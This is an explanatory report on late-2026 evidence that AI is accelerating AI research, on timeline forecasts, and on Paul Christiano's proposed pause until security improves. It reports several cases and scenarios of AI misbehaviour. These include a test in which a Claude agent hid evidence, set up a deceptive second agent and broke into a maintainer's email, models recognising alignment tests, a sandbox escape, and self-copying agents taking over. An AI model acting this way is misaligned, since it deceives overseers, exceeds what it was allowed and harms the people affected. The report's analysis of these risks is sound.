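They do not estimate the lost speed, but it could make a company hesitate. If strict compartments slowed research by a fifth, a developer would make about nine and a half months of progress in a year, losing nearly two and a half months to a rival that did not use them. If the rival's security were weak, a thief could steal the methods both companies know from the rival instead, and the careful developer would have given up part of its lead without protecting those methods.

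These drawbacks of security would matter less during the halt Christiano wants, because developers would already have stopped looking for better training methods. Security could still slow safety research, which would continue during the halt and depends on the same code and conversations. Secrecy can also hinder oversight, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed.

Christiano estimates that fixing security would take months at the least, and possibly six to 12, according to Constantin. RAND's list of measures helps explain why it could not be much faster. A company can withdraw access to a folder in an afternoon, but it needs longer to vet thousands of employees, separate networks that researchers built to share everything, check the origin of hardware and move sensitive work into new facilities. It then has to test its defenses, ideally by having skilled people attack them.

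Whether Christiano's estimate of six to 12 months is realistic depends on the attacker. It seems plausible for the third security level, which developers can start work on immediately and without new buildings, but that level is not designed to stop a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for security against states by 2028 or 2029, and even the start of 2028 is more than a year after November 2026. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because developers must plan for these years ahead. Government help and a higher priority within the companies might make that security possible sooner, but a pause that lasted until developers could withstand China's most determined efforts could easily last longer than Christiano estimates.

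## July to November 2026: evidence of faster AI research and Christiano's rising estimates of risk

Christiano thinks developers need at least several months to secure their models and research, and he fears that AI too powerful to control could arrive in about the same time. Whether he is right depends largely on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Outsiders knew little about this until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more.

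### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His estimate is much lower than eight because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

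OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a human put in. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they had much more compute.

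OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Three days later, Christiano took that goal as a prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess was anywhere from several months to several years.

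Humans still did much of the difficult work, including choosing research priorities and judging results. Over the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its usage figures did, because the tasks that AI does worst take up a growing share of researchers' time.

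These figures describe how researchers work, but METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

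The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

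METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

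Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of research as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

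### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Perhaps each company's rate of progress doubled once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic adopted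 it later.

This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted several curves to past scores and checked which best predicted held-back scores. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This also fits METR's view that non-AI factors contributed in late 2025. But METR, which had internal data that nostalgebraist did not, still thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026. A one-time change in training would leave Anthropic at about twice its old pace, whereas AI assistance should push the pace higher as the models improve, but a year of data is too little to show which is happening.

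### Mathematical results

AI systems also solved several well-known mathematical problems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

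These results show that AI can do original research as well as routine work. They are less informative about how fast AI research will advance. A mathematician or a computer program can check a proof without running an experiment, but a new training method may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics.

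### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In the same post, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, partly to support a proposal to limit AI progress by this measure. The data covered 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which gave them their estimate of a sevenfold acceleration.

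The turning point may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw notes that, by common account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI might therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods its human researchers had already found, and then used compute that had accumulated in the meantime.

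Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would explain less than half of the fall in loss over nine months at the new rate. But if OpenAI had been unable to scale up, the old rate understates how fast loss would otherwise have fallen, so gw's explanation could account for much more. If gw is right, loss will soon fall more slowly again, once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Broader measures of ability show no such sharp break, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. On 5 December, some METR researchers offered a possible reason why these measures show no break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and loss does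 not capture this. A model could therefore become much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at long chains of reasoning. METR described this as a hypothesis that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He stressed that loss does not measure what models learn through reinforcement learning. The loss data are therefore weaker evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion than METR's work at Anthropic. They show that one input to better models improved unusually fast at one company.

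### When the feedback loop speeds up

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a company can double its pace of research without starting one. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this condition with a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips.

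To double software quality once, researchers must therefore multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each further doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Suppose that AI now does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research each month. After each doubling, the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is then:

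2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. With r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. At r = 1 the time stays the same, which matches Forethought's threshold. Forethought gives human history as an example of r above 1. Twice as many people could farm twice as much land, but they also found better ways to farm, so output more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner.

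Small differences in r have large effects. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes two months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes less than nine months with r = 1.5 and about nine years with r = 0.7. AI research can still become much faster after automation without exploding, since even with r = 0.7 the first year would bring more than three doublings, compared with two at the old pace.

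Davidson and Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a midpoint of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. With r fixed at 1.5, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in under ten months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached whatever limits exist.

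The formula also assumes that doubling AI labor doubles the amount of research, which is false if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this assumption with data on staff and compute at four AI companies, and its two models produce opposite results. Labor can largely replace compute in the first model, but in the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of either helps little without more of the other.

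METR's report adds a little evidence against the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if Anthropic really doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, extra research labor must help even when compute doesn't keep up. This isn't evidence against a moderate bottleneck, in which compute stops the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also doesn't settle whether researchers need ever larger training runs to find the best new methods.

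A moderate bottleneck would still allow very fast progress. If compute capped research at five times the old pace, software that had been doubling every six months would double about every five weeks. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before METR's report, but "far from inevitable".

Another delay could come at the start. Forethought notes that the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand human experts. Falling computing costs would soon change this, but AI would be able to do all of a researcher's work somewhat before research effort increased greatly.

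### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tried to translate METR's findings into forecast dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier.

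They calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly the result if AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. They consider speeding up progress 1.7 times much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute.

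Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has if it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most confident of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

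They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up in research for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
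| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these estimates rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If METR has misjudged how much of the speed-up AI caused, that one error would make several of the dates wrong. The full model is especially sensitive, and its date moves later if it must also match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, since that implies less momentum. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought they were unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

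Earlier in 2026, forecasters had also expected much slower progress. In February, Kwa's simple model put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The pace of progress surprised people who study these questions closely. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, and also to expect more large revisions, possibly toward slower progress.

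### Why Christiano expects humans to lose control

Faster research worries Christiano because he thinks developers don't know how to make the resulting AI safe. He fears that agents trained to maximize reward will seek power and hide their actions, and he wrote in September that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theoretical possibility.

Today a developer can often notice such behavior and correct it in the next model. During an intelligence explosion, developers would have much less time to do so before a far more capable model arrived, and mistakes would have worse consequences. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting humans control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the explosion.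 People would then have to be able to trust those systems before knowing how to align superintelligence.

Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice a problem in time. He thinks that even if they did, weak security would make stopping risky, because a thief could take the model or the methods and continue the work.

One reason for optimism is that current AI systems mostly seem to behave well. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how much this tells us about much more powerful systems. Good behavior in tests is also becoming weaker evidence of alignment. METR researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that can recognize an alignment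 test may behave well only for the test. This makes it harder to rule out that current models are hiding bad intentions, though it doesn't show that they are.

Christiano gave his first set of estimates on 9 September and raised them in his November interview:

| Date | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
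| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | AI takeover within one year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | AI takeover within one year | Developers move at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | AI takeover within three years | Developers move at full speed | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

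The November figures differ mostly because they depend on different conditions. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and half of those cases end in takeover, the risk at full speed is about 17%. His overall figure is lower because developers might slow down. The coin-flip estimate and September's 15% both cover three years, but only the coin-flip estimate is conditional on nobody taking precautions that would slow development much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes that estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if "we press ahead as fast as we can".

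It is less clear how much his overall estimate for the next year rose. Constantin reported it as "about 10%", which would be two and a half times September's 4%. But Christiano said only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%. People usually compare small probabilities by ratio, and by that measure 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%. Still, his concern clearly grew. He told Patel that the situation had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and that what had been a hypothetical risk was now a severe one over the next six to 12 months.

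Nobody can check such numbers against past cases. Christiano described his September figures as a way to state "subjective beliefs" and show roughly how big he thought the problem was. He said he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates. His views are also not fully independent of METR's, since METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which he founded.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

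Erdil accepts much of what Christiano and Kokotajlo say about the stakes, but doubts that AI can improve itself so quickly on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He told Patel that an intelligence explosion requires this self-improvement to continue through many orders of magnitude. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Patel summarized Erdil's view as around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, compared with more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

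Neither of them thought this difference in probability was huge. Erdil still expects rapid progress, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027 and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A 10% to 20% chance of superintelligence within three years is also high for an event that Christiano thinks humans would probably fail to control. But someone who shares Erdil's view would expect more time to improve security and be less willing to give up a year of progress to get it.

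Wider surveys give later dates. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These forecasts don't directly contradict Christiano's, because AI could automate AI research long before it reached that level in every occupation, if progress then stalled. The panel also answered before METR, OpenAI and Anthropic released most of the evidence described here. Still, a panelist who expected an intelligence explosion by 2028 would hardly have answered 2050, so most of the panel must have considered one unlikely.

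People who use AI at work often see less change than forecasters predict. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reader who works with AI every day says he sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

Slowing revenue growth also suggests that AI progress has not sped up, and Patel asked Christiano about it. If models were improving twice as fast as before, one might expect customers to spend more. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, Fortune reported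 in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

The AI Futures Project can't easily dismiss this, because in August it had begun using revenue to help forecast when AI would automate coding, though it preferred to measure how much AI sped up engineers' work. Anthropic's growth slowed from a very fast pace, however, and 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Revenue also measures what customers will pay for released models, while the feedback loop depends on unreleased models that a company uses for its own research. The loop could speed up while sales were flat, at least until the company needed more revenue to buy chips.

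## 9 to 16 November 2026: what Christiano proposed

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation board on 9 September 2026. His statement at the time listed several steps frontier developers could still take against the danger, including coordinating better, adopting common safety standards and slowing development when necessary, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider's coverage. He also wanted coordination within and between countries to keep developers around the world in step, but he did not call for an immediate halt.

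Two months later, Christiano wanted developers to slow down immediately. Constantin reports that Christiano attributed his change of view partly to METR's findings at Anthropic and partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano made the proposal first in Toronto and then, in different words, on Patel's podcast.

### Three nights in Toronto

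Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hosts the annual lectures. He also serves on the committee that nominates the lecturers, along with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. The AI Safety Foundation lists the three evenings as follows:

| Date | Lecture | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | *AI alignment: What's working and what's not* | What recent AI behavior reveals about the difficulty of alignment |
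| 10 November | *Staying in control of self-improving AI* | Whether human oversight can keep up if AI speeds up its own development |
| 11 November | *Governing transformative AI* | How scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation could help manage the risks |

Hinton introduced the first lecture by admitting that, throughout his career, he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

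Christiano told the audience that most of them were more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from anything else. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, compares this risk with the leading causes of death in the United States, which include heart disease, cancer and accidental injury.

One of his examples came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, and the software's maintainers obstructed it. The agent hid evidence of its actions, then set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. A single test can't show how often agents behave like this, but it does show that an agent could combine several kinds of deception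 to finish a task.

Christiano also discussed the need for a way to slow or stop AI, and a hack earlier in 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that the past three to six months had looked "extremely alarming" to people who follow the field closely. He thought they resembled what one might see "shortly before something really bad would happen".

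He also explained why people might struggle to stay in control. He said AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants. An AI system that was resisting control could also recruit human allies, or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or the government or a company was abusing it. Gibbs (2026) reports these remarks in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The night he made them is uncertain because Newsweek dates the opening lecture a day later than the organizer does.

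### The governance program

The third lecture covered subjects close to the measures in his September statement. These subjects also correspond to two problems of competition he described during the week.

One problem is that a developer that notices a danger may carry on because "if I don't do this, someone else will". Christiano warned that this attitude could lead to a "race to the bottom among AI developers". Shared safety standards would weaken the excuse, because rivals held to the same standards would gain less from one developer's caution. But the standards would work only if someone could tell whether each company met them. That is a job for scientific oversight, and it becomes harder if models behave differently when they recognize a test.

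The other problem is between countries. Christiano described a situation in which the United States decides that further development is unsafe, but important AI technology has already reached an adversary. American leaders could continue work they consider dangerous, or stop while the other country went on. He called this "one of the most likely ways" that things could go extremely badly. International cooperation could give them a third choice, if the adversary also agreed to stop. Better security would help earlier, by keeping the technology from the adversary.

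### "Not training GPT-7"

Christiano told his Toronto audience there was a reasonable chance that, within a year or two, AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it down. He doubted they would be able to. He thought people should probably "slow down immediately until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down ...".

He said that slowing down meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while safeguards improved. GPT-7 would presumably be OpenAI's next generation of models, and he was a member of the board that controls OpenAI, so he was including the company's own future products among the models nobody should train yet.

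The example is easy to understand but would make a poor rule, because OpenAI could train a far more capable model under another name, and other companies use other names. "Bigger, smarter models" avoids that problem but needs a baseline. The 2023 open letter used GPT-4, which already existed. A rule based on Christiano's phrase would have to specify which current model is the limit and how to compare new models with it. A model can also become smarter without getting bigger, as when it is trained further with reinforcement learning.

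### What he told Patel

Five days after the last lecture, Patel released his interview with Christiano, who spoke as a private citizen. Christiano said at the start that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be "very costly and painful", partly because the frontier developers' security was too weak.

His call for a pause focused on security. He said developers should not keep improving pre-training and reinforcement learning while their security was so poor, and that doing so was bad for American national security. He said "they should stop that right now" about work on algorithms that others could easily pick up or steal.

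Christiano was more definite on the podcast about what kind of research should stop. The discussion of theft and leaks took up about 18 minutes of the 99-minute episode. It was followed by a chapter of about six minutes that Patel titled "The case for pausing now instead of later".

### Bigger models or better methods

The two wordings would stop different work. If developers followed each of them literally, the results would be:

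| Work | Toronto wording | Podcast wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model with existing methods | Stops | Continues |
| Looking for better training methods in small experiments | Continues | Stops |
| Training a larger model with new methods | Stops | Stops |
| Selling and using existing models | Continues | Continues |

The difference would be large after a year. Suppose again that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Under the podcast wording, developers could keep training larger models, with four times as much effective compute by the end of the year as at the start. Under the Toronto wording, they could not train larger models for the year but could keep acquiring chips and improving their methods. Their first large run afterwards could use 12 times as much effective compute as the last one before the halt. Under both wordings together,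 they could not train larger models for a year and could then use four times as much effective compute.

Each wording also leaves open one route by which an advance can reach a rival. A developer that kept training larger models with existing methods would produce more capable ones, and a thief could steal their weights as easily as before. If it instead stopped training larger models but kept looking for better methods, it would add to its research secrets, which are harder to guard than weights.

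Christiano worries about both kinds of theft, so he may want both kinds of work to stop. He may also have used "GPT-7" in Toronto as shorthand for the next big advance, which would probably need new methods anyway. But companies would need to know which he meant to carry out the proposal. A company that halted only its algorithm research could keep spending heavily on larger training runs and still claim to be doing what he asked on the podcast.

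Neither wording settles whether to allow research that makes models both safer and more capable, such as work on the better graders Christiano hopes for. Training a coding agent with a grader that detects when the agent has tampered with its tests would make it cheat less, and probably program better too. A strict halt would forbid work on such a grader because it improves reinforcement learning. An exception for safety research would allow it, but companies could then describe much of their capabilities research as safety research.

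### When the halt would end

In Toronto, Christiano wanted to wait for "infrastructure to slow down later". In his summary of the podcast, Patel writes only that developers must secure their weights and research secrets. Security is part of that infrastructure, but slowing down also requires people who can recognize the danger in time and institutions that can act on it, both of which Christiano thinks are lacking.

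Suppose developers fixed their security in nine months, within the six to 12 months Christiano thought it might take, but governments still had no way to halt a dangerous project. Developers could resume under the podcast proposal, but under the Toronto proposal they would have to wait, perhaps for years, until governments had such a way, which companies could not build by themselves.

In his summary of the interview, Mowshowitz adds alignment as a condition, writing that the pause should last until both "our security and alignment" are ready. That could take much longer still, since Christiano doubts that any current approach gives better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Constantin's account is closer to Patel's because it ties the halt only to the developers' current security. Security alone is therefore probably the better reading of what Christiano said on the podcast,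 though he clearly wants progress on alignment too.

Even with the narrower condition, a pause agreement would have to specify the required level of security and who decides when a developer has reached it. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to declare themselves secure as early as possible.

The proposal is also unclear about who should stop. In Toronto Christiano said that "we" should slow down, and on the podcast he addressed the developers. Neither wording makes clear whether a company should stop if its competitors refuse to, or whether one that secures its research early may restart before the others. Allowing an early restart would reward good security but also pressure the remaining companies to resume before they were ready.

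### What he did not ask for

Gibbs reports that Christiano presented slowing down as a delay in training more capable models while safeguards improved, not as giving up AI. During the delay, customers could find new uses for existing models, researchers could study how those models work and why they misbehave, and security staff would have more to do.

Each version of Christiano's proposal has a condition that would end the pause, although nobody can say how soon the broader conditions would be met. He did not ask for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and his proposal is more limited than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban.

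Some listeners thought Christiano should ask for more, given his fears. Dellinger wrote that Christiano's remark about AI accidents made one want to ask why he and his colleagues were "continuing to build the death machine". Christiano had partly answered this in his September statement, where he wrote that joining OpenAI's board was not a particular endorsement or criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A board member can press for changes from inside the organization, but may not get them.

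### What he conceded

Christiano admitted to Patel that few people share his view that developers should stop now. He also said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He did not say what anyone at either company thought about a pause.

If he is right, the main obstacle to a pause is disagreement inside the two companies, more than any practical difficulty in stopping. But "everyone" is a demanding condition, since it includes executives who have promised investors rapid growth and researchers whose job is to find better training methods. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would also leave out Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers, so someone at either company who wanted to stop might still vote against it for fear that those rivals would continue.

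## November 2026: the argument for stopping before the danger is plain

Fear that rivals would carry on is the usual reason for rejecting a pause. Christiano makes it a reason to pause early. His lectures and his interview with Patel together contain this argument:

1. AI may go from having moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months.
2. During those months, developers will see that going on is unsafe and will want to slow down.
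3. By then a rival, most likely China, may hold the model weights or know the methods behind them.
4. The United States must then either continue work it thinks unsafe or stop while the rival goes on.
5. Developers should therefore slow down now, until slowing down later is possible.

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for time to write safety rules. Christiano worries that a halt might no longer work by the time everyone wants one.

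### The evidence behind the premises

Christiano's case for a sudden jump in ability depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. In his second Toronto lecture, he added a comparison with mathematics. According to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026), Christiano argued that the mathematical advances AI had helped produce in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He accepted that machine learning is "messier" and more often short of compute, but thought the money and attention going into it might make up for that. The comparison shows that a field can change within weeks, though training methods are harder to check than proofs.

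In the same lecture he said he saw no evidence that AI progress would slow in the next four years. He thought there was "material risk" of an AI takeover even within six to 18 months, and fixing security may take at least that long.

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after a model escaped its sandbox, so developers have already wanted to slow down once. But they have to recognize a danger before they can react to it, and Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for that. If he is right, a plan to stop once the danger is obvious could fail even without any theft.

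The evidence about theft is stronger. Outside reviews rate security at OpenAI and Anthropic at about a level that does not keep out state attackers. That shows China could probably steal a great deal, but not that it has done so or would quickly use what it stole.

The dilemma in the fourth premise disappears if the rival stops too. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A theft would partly remove that objection, since China would no longer be far behind. But it would also give China more to gain by continuing, so it could make China either more or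 less willing to stop.

### The chance of being able to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track how dangerous an advance is, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold back when safety requires it. Christiano doubts that developers and governments have enough of either. Gibbs quotes him as saying that people may already be at a stage where "our brakes are not good enough".

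A simple formula shows how the two abilities combine. It is only an illustration, and neither the formula nor the numbers come from Christiano:

chance of being able to stop = d × [(1 − s) + s × a]

Here d is the chance that people notice the danger in time, s is the chance that the weights or methods have leaked to a rival by then, and a is the chance that a rival that has them also stops. If nobody notices the danger, nobody stops. If people notice it and nothing has leaked, the United States can stop by itself. If the weights or methods have leaked, stopping works only if the rival stops too.

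With d = 0.7, s = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the result is:

0.7 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2] = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

If better security cuts the chance of a leak from 0.5 to 0.1, the result rises to:

0.7 × [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2] = 0.7 × 0.92 ≈ 0.64

Other improvements help too:

| Change from the starting case | d | s | a | Chance of being able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42% |
| Better security | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 64% |
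| Better detection of danger | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 54% |
| A rival more willing to stop | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 56% |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% |

Improving security produces the largest single gain here, partly because the example starts with poor security and improves it a lot. With a 70% chance of noticing the danger, even perfect security could not raise the result above 70%. If the rival were certain to stop, a leak would make no difference, so someone who expects China to be as frightened as the United States should care less about theft than Christiano does.

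The most important of several things the formula leaves out is that a rival can catch up without stealing anything. Suppose a rival that steals nothing still has a 50% chance of reaching the same point before the United States has made its AI safe. The chance of being able to stop for long enough is then 28% with poor security and 39% with good security. Better security adds about 11 percentage points instead of 22, and the rival's willingness to stop matters more.

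The three chances may also depend on each other. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes Christiano's scenario of a swarm of AI agents that takes control of the company that built it and copies itself elsewhere. Agents able to do that would probably also hide the danger, so a leak would be most likely in the cases where nobody noticed in time. No rival government would hold the copies, so there would be nobody to negotiate with.

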